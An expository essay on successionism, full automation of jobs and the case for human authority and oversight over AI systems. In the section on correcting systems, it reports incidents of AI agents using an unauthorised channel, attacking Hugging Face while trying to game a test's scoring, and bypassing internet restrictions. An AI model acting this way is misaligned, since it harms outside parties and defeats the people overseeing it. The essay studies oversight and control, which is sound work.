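Shiller assumes the first two premises and defends the third by comparison with global warming. Most people think it wrong to enrich themselves by ruining the climate, even though the future people who suffer would owe their existence to that choice. If it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small gain, he argues, it is hard to explain why people would have no reason to make it much better through a small sacrifice. He rules out force and suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final one would have its artificial descendants for company.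 He claims only that this would be "the good and decent thing" to do, not that people have a duty to do it.

Shiller's conclusion is about who should live in the future. Extending it to who should direct the future requires the further premise that beings with better lives or better minds ought to govern. Many people would reject that premise for humans, since happier or cleverer citizens don't get more votes.

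The cosmist case for an eventual successor does not directly support handing decisions to AI today. In the imaginary clinic, the model's better record may be a good reason to let it diagnose, but it does not make the model a worthy successor. Shiller's successor is conscious, wise and caring, and an accurate diagnostic program may be none of these. A cosmist could therefore want people to keep every important decision until a successor has proved worthy. De Garis thought that for about thirty years brain-like computers would "help human experts in decision making". Sutton, who compares AI with children, has said, "We guide them, teach them, but ultimately, they grow into their own beings." His comparison also suggests a transition, since parents make the important decisions while their children are young.

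Someone can let AI make many of today's decisions without being a cosmist. This distinction became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken of turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei replied the same day that he did not want to surrender human free will to AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). In his reply, quoted at length in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he calls governance by AI "a terrible idea" but considers it often desirable for AI to drive a car or design a cancer drug by itself. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism.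 I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Whatever Amodei privately believes, opposing governance by AI is compatible with letting AI do such tasks by itself.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that many successionist arguments defend the modest claim that some form of succession may eventually happen and even be desirable, then rely on the bolder claim that the kinds of succession likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. A thoughtful successor chosen after long reflection would support the first claim, but it would not show that the winner of a commercial race is worthy.

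### Who counts as better

Successionists disagree about what would make a successor better. Verdon judges a successor by how much energy it captures, Shiller by its well-being, and Faggella by standards that include consciousness and moral value. A vast industrial system that felt nothing could do very well by Verdon's measure and have no value by the other two. Samuel denies that anyone can rank species from a cosmic standpoint. In her view, value is always value to someone, and people are valuable to themselves.

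Cosmists can answer that this makes any group's interests immune to outside criticism. Page's charge of speciesism rests on the idea that being human, like belonging to a race, doesn't make someone's interests count for more. That is a good reason to care about conscious machines if they exist, but it doesn't show that they should replace anyone. People who extended rights to others in the past did not have to disappear to make room for them. Shiller would reply that resources are finite, so every human life uses resources that could have supported a better artificial one.

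*Eigenism* (2026) compares the temptation to replace humanity with Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. The comparison works against successionists who simply add up the value in the universe, but less well against Shiller, whose artificial beings would each live better than a person does. *Eigenism* also holds that well-being matters morally only if it is connected to a community, which would count against billions of interchangeable agents.

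### Consent and irreversibility

Kulveit objects that most people would not consent to succession because they want their children to inherit the future, so it would require force or trickery. Shiller avoids force by making replacement voluntary, but he also accepts that people may have a right to bear natural children. Humanity would then survive wherever some group went on having them, so the replacement would probably never be completed.

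Another cosmist reply is that AI systems are our children. The economist Robin Hanson means this literally in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026). He argues that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is a later thing that inherits features from an earlier one, with or without DNA. AI systems inherit human culture, and evolved creatures tend to indulge even very different descendants. A commenter replied that people rarely care about descendants as such, and instead care about particular people they know and about humanity in general. Hanson's definition also leaves open the question of consent, because parents who leave everything to one child can still wrong the others.

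Succession might also be impossible to undo, because people couldn't reverse it if it had killed them. Kulveit argues that people don't yet understand consciousness or value well enough to know what replacing humanity would destroy. He would rather humanity became much wiser first, and allows that it might then decide to hand over to machines. De Garis feared the opposite mistake, freezing evolution at the human level forever. But a delay doesn't commit humanity to that, because people could still choose succession later.

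People can delay a handover only if they can stay in control in the meantime. *Being Against Handoverism* opposes handing control to AI, but argues that the proposed alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last once superintelligent AI exists. The only alternative it considers no worse than a handover is not building such systems. If that is right, a cosmist who wants to test a successor before trusting it has a reason to join the Terrans for now.

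### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit mainly asks why successionism attracts people, whether or not it is true. Many AI developers know the argument that their work could end in catastrophe, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, and they have learned from history that technology usually improves life. Kulveit argues that these beliefs and feelings conflict, and that ideas spread when they relieve the discomfort. Successionism relieves a lot of it by making developers heroes on the winning side and promising a good future. Kulveit adds that chatbots may spread softer versions, such as talk of partnership and cosmic evolution, though he is unsure of the overall effect.

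Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He thought someone could write much the same essay about the AI safety movement. Kulveit had said he was setting aside whether successionist claims are true, and put brief counter-arguments in an appendix. His account gives developers a reason to be suspicious when successionism appeals to them, but it does not address Shiller's premises.

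### Merging with the machines

De Garis's cyborgs hope to avoid the war between cosmists and Terrans by having everyone become an artilect. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman made a similar argument in 2016 and 2017. He expected conflict between two species that both want to dominate, and Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes his conclusion that "a merge is our best scenario". The merger might involve electrodes in the brain, close friendship with a chatbot or, in its extreme form, uploading minds to computers. According to Mills, Musk has backed technology that adds computing power to the brain so that people keep an advantage.

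Both men present merging mainly as a way for humanity to survive or keep up, whereas de Garis's cyborgs also want to experience becoming gods. Altman's public emphasis has since changed. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", according to The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*. That November, he said people should have agency over the future.

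De Garis's Terrans see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect, and his own figures support this view. He estimates that a handheld artilect would process 10⁴⁰ bits a second and that the brain processes 10¹⁶, so if someone joined the two, her brain would do one part in 10²⁴ of the processing. She might then have no effective authority over what the combined system does.

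## The replacement case for automating the whole job

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that machines should do all the work, though not that they should succeed humanity. They write on behalf of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They consider the choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them a false one, because they expect somebody to build the replacements anyway. Their argument has four premises.

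1. A tool that assists a worker can achieve only as much as the worker's time and effort allow.
2. A machine that does the whole job removes this limit.
3. Competition favours whoever removes the limit, so full automation will come.
4. The gains will far exceed the losses, so people should hasten it.

Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning a room. A cleaner with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm works faster but still has to be in the room. If a humanoid robot can do everything the cleaner does, a manufacturer can build a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once with no workers. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

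Supporters of full automation accept that AI will assist people in the short run, because its abilities are still limited. A study showing that people and AI work well together today therefore doesn't refute their argument. They expect people to receive the benefits, such as longer lives, less pain and more joy. Unlike successionism, their argument doesn't require machines to be worthy successors.

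### How much a person slows the work

Barnett and colleagues give no formula, but Amdahl's law, the 1967 rule from parallel computing that a commenter cited against cyborgism, expresses their first premise well. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share s of it has to stay with a person. An AI system does the rest k times faster. The person's part still takes s, the rest now takes (1 − s)/k, and dividing the old time by the new gives

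speed-up = 1/(s + (1 − s)/k).

If a person keeps half the work on a ten-hour report and an AI does the other half 100 times faster, the report takes five hours and three minutes, a speed-up of about 2. If the person keeps only a tenth, it takes about 65 minutes, a speed-up of about 9.2. Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise the speed-up above 1/s, where s is the share of the work the person keeps, because that share would still take as long as before.

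| Share left to the person | Speed-up at k = 10 | Speed-up at k = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |

Removing a person who does a tenth of the work roughly doubles the speed-up when k is 10 and multiplies it by eleven when k is 100. The better the machine becomes, the more an employer gains by removing the person. By the same formula, speeding up a small part of a job achieves little. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on hardware design, gives the example of a stage that takes 20 per cent of the time. Making that stage 20 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast.

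*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides the human effort in working with AI agents into specifying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting it and splitting the job into pieces, and assumes that each grows in proportion to the size of the job. In a simulation where 30 per cent of decisions were new to the agent, a more capable agent cut the human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the size of the job still doubled the total human effort.

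In Liang's model, human effort stays proportional to the size of the job until the AI can handle all of it, and then drops to a small fixed amount. Barnett and colleagues draw a similar contrast between assistance and replacement. But the model's result follows from its assumptions, and Liang calls it the prediction most likely to be wrong. If an agent learned what the person wanted while doing the job, human effort could grow far more slowly than the job. Assistance would then be much less limited than the first premise implies.

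### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law describes how quickly a job gets done, not how well. Liang gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. Over 100 independent steps, it completes the whole job correctly only 37 per cent of the time. A person who spends an hour finding the mistakes slows the work down but may also make it usable. At 99.9 per cent per step, the agent succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, and the same hour is harder to justify.

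The formula also assumes that the person and the AI take turns. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that overlapping production and checking can shorten a project even when the total work stays the same. Hiring several reviewers can also shorten it. But neither change saves human labour, which is what the room-cleaning example is about. If a cleaner with good tools needs only six minutes per room, a thousand rooms still take 100 hours of human work.

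People may also take on more work once AI makes it cheap. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's fixed division of the work with Gustafson's law, under which the workload grows with the machine. With a tenth of the time left to the person and k = 100, Gustafson's speed-up is

0.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1.

In a ten-hour day, the person does one hour of work and the AI does work that would have taken her 900 hours. This is possible only if the extra output needs no extra human attention. A doctor could use an AI to search one patient's record far more thoroughly without spending longer on the case, but she could not take on ninety times as many patients and still decide every treatment.

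Finally, people are not the only cause of delay. Liang notes that laboratory experiments and clinical trials take time however capable the AI is. Suppose a person's work takes up a tenth of the time a job needs, waiting for blood cultures takes another tenth, and an AI does the remaining 80 per cent 100 times faster. The whole job is then 4.8 times faster. If the AI also does the person's share 100 times faster, the job is still only 9.2 times faster than it was originally, because the cultures take as long as before.

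### Whether machines can take over whole jobs

A machine removes the human limit only if it does the whole job. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and Google's James Manyika doubt that developers can get there by automating as much as possible and fixing the failures. They write that "imperfect automation is not a first step toward perfect automation", any more than jumping halfway across a canyon is a first step towards clearing it.

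Advocates of replacement argue for automating the whole job because designers build automation tools so that the user no longer needs expertise. If such a tool fails, the user may have lost the skill to take over. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots, as its designers intended. The startled crew had little recent practice at flying by hand. They stalled an aeroplane that was still flyable, and it crashed.

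Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, which projects flight information into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. Airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with this display than when they use automatic landing. They argue that a tool that assists an expert can be useful without being nearly perfect, but a tool that replaces the expert has to work almost every time. General Motors opened a highly automated factory in Michigan in 1984, but its robots put Buick bumpers on Cadillacs and painted one another. The company closed the plant in 1992.

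These cases show that automating too early can be worse than assisting, but not that full automation is out of reach. Mechanize could reply that developers learn from failed attempts and can test their systems where failures do little harm. Autor and Manyika themselves note that in driving, for example, AI already assists drivers, runs driverless taxis in some cities, and may eventually make human drivers unnecessary. They predicted that AI would not be ready for full automation for most of the next decade, which is compatible with the claim that it will be ready eventually.

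Most jobs also include tasks that are easy to overlook. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives the example of radiologists, for whom reading mammograms is one of 27 tasks. Others include comforting patients and planning care with colleagues. In 2018, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That research predates today's language models, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do now, but it does show why an impressive result on one task may leave much of the job with a person.

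Economic models disagree about whether people will keep any tasks permanently. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes a limit on computing power, so people go on doing an essential physical task forever if replacing them would take more than will ever exist. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the economy becomes fully automated in the limit, even when a shortage in one task holds back all the others. That result requires machine productivity to grow without bound as data accumulates. The disagreement comes largely from these different assumptions about the limits on machines, and neither paper settles which is right.

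### Whether assistance creates more value

Brynjolfsson's main objection is that replacing workers is a poor way to create value. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago. Machines would have herded sheep, made pots and bled the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and Brynjolfsson argues that technology that extends people's abilities is more likely to produce them.

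In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make a similar argument, distinguishing technologies that automate existing tasks from those that create new tasks for people. Fibre-optic cable, for instance, gave electricians new and more complicated things to install. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had specialties that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and colleagues believe such new tasks are the main reason automation has not steadily reduced labour's share of income.

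Mechanize has a strong reply to both arguments. Daedalus automated the jobs of his day but not the job of inventing new ones, whereas Barnett and colleagues also want to automate the industries that support innovation. Barnett makes a similar point about new tasks in an earlier article. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for people in all work, so it could do the new tasks as well as the old ones. The historical record shows that people kept finding work when machines could do only some things, but it is a much weaker guide to what would happen if machines could do everything.

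Until then, AI that assists people may be the better investment. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a tool already in use at Schneider Electric, an electrical company, that suggests repairs and drafts maintenance reports, which engineers correct. The engineers reportedly finish these reports in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to make engineers more valuable, but they have no wage data and acknowledge that it could also increase competition for the work.

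The economist Joshua Gans argues in *wtf is pro worker ai* that people can't reliably predict which technologies will help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues have mixed feelings about tools that let less skilled people do expert work, because the existing experts may lose income. Gans points out that education does the same thing, and nobody calls universal literacy bad for workers. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) goes further and calls the distinction between automation and augmentation "conceptually vague" and "empirically undertested". If the critics are right, governments would struggle to favour one kind of AI over the other. Even then, Mechanize would still have to show that replacement creates more value than assistance.

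### Whether competition makes the outcome inevitable

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the bottom. As evidence, they list inventions that several people made independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, money and tax-collecting bureaucracies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

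They acknowledge that societies have restricted some technologies, but argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas could replace it. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. Human cloning looks like an exception, but they say it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They expect AI to bring large advantages quickly, so a country that refused it would fall behind.

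Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this theory as a kind of predestination. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, so having the ingredients for a technology does not guarantee its use. Drago also calls the theory unfalsifiable, because whenever people hold a technology back, the theory's defenders can say it must not have offered a decisive advantage. This objection has some force, because Barnett and colleagues set no date by which their prediction would have failed.

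Drago's main example of steering technology is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported it for years while fossil fuels were cheaper, and it eventually became competitive. Barnett and colleagues could fit this into their account, since electricity from a solar panel is as useful as electricity from coal. The example helps Drago only if people assisted by AI can perform about as well as AI working alone. Amdahl's law suggests people assisted by AI will struggle to match the speed of AI alone wherever a person has to attend to every case.

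Drago's speculative answer is that people threatened by automation will pay for tools that keep them competitive. These tools would have more customers than automation sold to companies, so their makers could learn and improve faster. He concedes that he can't guarantee success, and that the incentive to build these tools may weaken once many people have lost their incomes. Both sides hope to supply the markets they predict. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models for individual users, and Barnett and colleagues end their essay by advertising jobs at Mechanize.

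Another objection is that firms may automate even when automation is not more productive. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms may do so to weaken workers' bargaining position. Suppose a firm produces goods worth 100, of which its workers receive 60 and its owners 40. If automation reduces output to 95 and workers' pay to 40, the owners receive 55, so they gain even though the firm produces less. Brynjolfsson adds that American tax law favours replacing workers, because it taxes income from labour more heavily than income from capital.

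Governments could change the tax law, so this part of the pressure to automate is a political choice, not a physical constraint. Mechanize could answer that a country that discouraged automation would fall behind one that didn't. That follows where automation is more productive, but not in cases like the firm above, where discouraging automation would raise output. Acemoglu and colleagues concede, in Mechanize's favor, that AI that complements workers may turn out to be infeasible or less profitable, but they doubt that this fully explains its scarcity.

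### Whether the gains would outweigh the losses

Even if full automation is inevitable, it doesn't follow that anyone should hasten it. Drago asks why people who believe in inevitability need to act at all. Barnett and colleagues can answer that they are making automation arrive sooner. Earlier automation could bring earlier medical cures, which might save people who would otherwise die. But if timing matters that much, it may matter just as much that societies have the time they need to prepare.

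Preparation matters because most people live on what they earn. In the earlier article, which Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that wages had roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. This contradicts the case for full automation less than it seems to, because people can live on other income. Mechanize expects investments, charity and government support to replace wages. It points out that rich countries already redistribute money on a huge scale, although the wealthy would presumably prefer them not to.

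Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" gives a reason to doubt that such payments would last. Workers have bargaining power and a voice in politics while production needs them, because they can withhold their labour. In a fully automated economy, they would depend on whoever controls the machines and could do little if the payments stopped. Today's redistribution takes place in countries that still need most of their people to work, so it is poor evidence about countries that don't. Drago compares such an economy to states that live on oil revenue, many of which neglect their citizens. Mechanize, however, cites Qatar as a country where such an arrangement has gone well. Barnett himself acknowledged that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case AGI could leave them worse off.

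The fourth premise therefore depends more on politics than on technology. The machines could produce all the wealth Barnett and colleagues expect, and most people could still end up worse off if they had no reliable claim on it.

### Tasks, jobs and decisions

Automating a task, automating a job and automating a decision are different things. An AI that reads a scan automates one of a radiologist's tasks. To automate the whole job, it would also have to do the other 26 tasks that Brynjolfsson mentions. Deciding whether a frail patient should have surgery is different from both, because the answer depends on what she wants from the rest of her life. A hospital could use AI to read every scan, write every report and book every operation, and still leave that decision to the patient and her doctor.

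A firm can also automate the decisions and keep the workers. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI system for aircraft maintenance that uses a camera on a technician's helmet and tells him what to inspect and repair. The technician needs no special training and mainly carries the camera and does the manual work. The airline still depends on human effort, so the limit in Mechanize's first premise still applies, but the technician no longer decides anything important.

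Firms can choose a level of automation between these extremes for each task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats automation as a spectrum and cites a dataset in which about 46 per cent of tasks are classed as suited to automation. A similar share are classed as better done with some human involvement. Even where human involvement is preferable, whether it survives competition depends largely on how much time it takes.

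Choosing goals can take very little time. In the room-cleaning example, somebody still has to decide which rooms to clean and what counts as clean, but one instruction can cover a thousand rooms. Suppose a manager spends one hour setting the goals of a project that would take people 10,000 hours, and AI does the rest 100 times faster. Her share of the work is 0.0001, and the overall speed-up is 99 instead of 100. A competitor who removed her would gain about 1 per cent in speed. If she also had to approve every result, her share might rise to a tenth, and the speed-up would fall to 9.2.

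Mechanize's argument is therefore much stronger against a person who steers each step, as the cyborgists propose, or who approves each case, than against one who only sets goals. But the one hour she spends setting goals would matter more if AI became much faster. At k = 1,000,000, it would limit the speed-up to about 9,900 times, roughly a hundredth of what full automation would achieve. A firm under enough pressure might then want to automate the choice of goals as well.

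## The case for human authority even where the machine is more accurate

Supporters of human authority can accept Mechanize's point that people slow the work down. Their four reasons for keeping certain decisions with people apply even where the machine is more accurate. Someone must be answerable for a decision, and the people it affects must be able to contest it. People must be able to correct a machine whose goals turn out wrong. And people tend to lose influence over institutions that no longer need them.

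### Someone must be answerable

Suppose the clinic's model misses the infection in the 62-year-old man's heart, and he dies. His family will want somebody to explain what happened, accept any blame and make amends. According to the argument from answerability, a person should make serious decisions because they need somebody who can do this, and a machine can't. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of accidents involving automated systems, Elish (2019) finds it reasonable to hold people accountable, because society can't hold machines to account in a way that serves justice.

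The best objection is that someone can answer for a decision without having made it. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Investigators traced the overdoses to a software error, and the resulting lawsuits were against the manufacturer, not the technicians at the controls. A hospital could similarly accept responsibility for everything its diagnostic model does, compensate patients harmed by the model and withdraw it if necessary.

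To show that a person must decide each case, supporters need another premise, perhaps that people take more care over decisions they will have to explain. That is plausible for a doctor who examines the patient herself, but less so for one signing her fortieth order of the morning.

### Reasons and appeals

The argument from contestability is about the person a decision affects. Suppose a model decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 95 per cent right, while human officials would get 90 per cent right. The model makes 500 mistakes instead of 1,000, so claimants as a group are better off. But those 500 people still need to find out why they lost and show that the decision was wrong. One of them may know something the record leaves out, such as that the office has confused her with someone of the same name.

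The argument assumes that a serious decision is acceptable only if the affected person can get reasons and challenge them, that whoever hears the challenge must be able to understand unexpected facts and change the result, and that only a person can properly do this. The last assumption is the weakest. An AI system might hear appeals sooner and more consistently than overworked officials. If it also corrected more mistakes, insisting on a human hearing would leave more people with wrong decisions. Supporters can reply that people are entitled to be heard by another person whatever the error rate, which seems more convincing for a prison sentence than for a parking fine.

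Even if the last premise is true, a person needs to decide only the appeals. If 800 of the 10,000 claimants appeal, officials can spend 12.5 times as long on each appeal as they could have spent on each original claim. But this works only if claimants receive reasons clear enough to dispute and know that they can appeal.

### Correcting a system with the wrong goals

The third argument is that people should keep the power to stop and change a machine because its developers can't be sure they have given it the right goals, its errors may become apparent only in use, and some of the resulting harm may be impossible to undo. De Garis's Terrans go further and would forbid godlike machines altogether.

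A simple calculation, which is this reference's own illustration, shows what the power is worth. Let p be the chance that the system's goals are seriously wrong, q the chance that people notice and stop it in time, and L the loss they would then prevent. The expected benefit is

p × q × L.

If p is 0.01, q is 0.5 and L is 1,000, the benefit is 5, so keeping the power is worthwhile if the harm from delays and mistaken interventions is less than 5. If people would notice only one in twenty errors in time, the benefit falls to 0.5. The best objection to the argument is that people may be unable to recognise the errors of a system that understands the subject better than they do. They may also "correct" it when it is right, as the doctor in the earlier example did in nine of her thirteen overrides.

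An incident in July 2026 shows why humans need to be able to correct AI agents and how hard it is to notice a problem in time. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI had not authorised the attack, but the episode doesn't show that the agents had any lasting goal beyond the test.

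Nobody exercised authority over each action. One person would have needed about 583 hours to read everything the agents exchanged, at 30 seconds per item, and would first have had to know the channel existed. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, and then moved to contain them.

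People did have authority over the organisation. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training through rewards) that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. This authority was effective because the training would have continued if the company's leaders had judged differently.

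But stopping a system is easier than correcting it, and the summer's pause did not solve the problem. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the new pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

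The incident is therefore a better argument for people deciding whether and under what conditions an organisation runs its agents than for people approving every step. It also raises the question of which people should decide. OpenAI's leaders could pause the training, but Hugging Face had no say in whether a test that put it at risk went ahead.

### People who are no longer needed

The fourth argument would apply even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. The first is that people control them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions need human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. According to the paper,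 this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

They expect people to lose both kinds of influence through the following steps.

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most roles, from office work to companionship.
2. Firms and states that use it outcompete those that keep people, so even reluctant ones follow.
3. As institutions come to need people less, people lose income, bargaining power and the ability to obstruct.
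4. Institutions pursue profit, power or attention with less regard for what people want.
5. People's losses in one area make it harder for them to defend themselves in the others.

About 60 per cent of American GDP is paid to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, which they mostly earn by working. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces.

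A state depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from its citizens' work. If they all stopped cooperating, it could lose that 80 per cent. If AI companies came to supply 90 per cent of revenue, the same refusal would threaten only 10 per cent. Citizens would still have the vote, but a government that ignored it would have less to fear. Kulveit and his co-authors compare this to states that live on oil revenue, as Drago does. They add that soldiers and police can refuse orders, a check on rulers that automated forces could remove.

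Culture has also depended on people to spread it. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on these institutions to keep one another in check would only shift the burden from one to another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, as Mechanize expects, people would depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes, so the state would gain leverage over them. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little say in how society develops. In the worse one, AI-run industry outbids them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

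The evidence for this argument is mainly historical comparisons, such as how South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after investing in public education. The argument also relies on forecasts of how far AI will replace people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technology will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A severe political backlash could prove that assumption wrong before people had lost much of their influence.

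The best objection is that keeping people in particular jobs doesn't make institutions need them. If a law forces a hospital to employ doctors to countersign a more accurate machine's diagnoses, the hospital is paying for doctors it doesn't need and has a reason to lobby against the law. Keeping doctors in charge of diagnosis would also do little to preserve people's influence over the state.

The case for human authority is much stronger in jobs where a refusal can restrain the powerful. A soldier who won't fire on protesters protects them even if a machine would aim better, and an official can protect people by refusing to carry out an illegal order. Rulers may prefer machines to such people because machines don't refuse on grounds of conscience.

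### The moral crumple zone

Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over and so protecting the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water. They shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Early news reports blamed human error, but one of the plant's filters had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the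 reactor down.

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were in a similar position when the autopilot handed them control. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, and regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Airbus knew that ice could block the speed sensors on this model and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

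In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off because Uber's system was driving. The local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver may have been looking at her phone, so some of the blame may have been fair, but she had not helped design the software or turn off the automatic braking.

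In these cases, the argument from answerability counts against human authority. If the clinic puts a doctor in charge so that somebody can answer for the model's mistakes, but she can't prevent them, the family will blame the wrong person. The managers who bought the model and set her workload may escape scrutiny. Accountability might even improve without a doctor in the loop, because the family could then blame only the clinic and the manufacturer.

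Elish says that automation has made flying much safer and that not every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. Her cases show that blame can fall on the wrong person, but a few well-known accidents can't show how often this happens.

### Oversight that people cannot perform

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the public policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He found that the policies rest on the assumption that people can provide the oversight required, while the evidence suggests that they can't. He argues that when such policies fail, they do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe. An agency can justify adopting the algorithm by promising that an official will catch its mistakes, and both the agency and the company that sold it can then avoid responsibility.

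One reason is that overseers often have many cases and little time, as Green notes in comments reported in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). People also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

If Green is right, a human signature doesn't satisfy any of the first three arguments. The official can't properly answer for a decision she had no time to consider. A claimant gains nothing from an appeal to someone who always agrees with the model, and overseers can't correct errors they never notice.

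Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval. People would keep their authority but do much of the deciding earlier, when they can still reject the system. The Hugging Face incident also supports deciding earlier, since decisions about the test's design could have protected the company better than a reviewer reading messages.

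### Time, information and the power to stop

Supporters of human authority can accept most of these criticisms. They reply that an organisation should give authority only to people who have the time and information to judge well and the power to stop the system. The operators at Three Mile Island could control the pumps but lacked information about the water, and the doctor who opened the model's notice an hour late had all the information but too little time to use it.

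Suppose the clinic's model issues 40 orders an hour. A doctor who needs six minutes to check each one properly can check only ten. If the clinic makes her responsible for all 40, she has 90 seconds for each and will probably become a moral crumple zone. The clinic could meet the requirement by employing four doctors or slowing the model down. It could also give her the ten orders where a mistake would do most harm and openly accept responsibility for the other 30 itself.

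Meeting the requirement can also mean removing the person. Elish reports that Google's self-driving car project gave up on having a human driver take over in difficult moments because it could not reasonably solve the handover problem. If nobody can usefully intervene, the honest options are to let the machine run alone and hold the company responsible, or not to use it.

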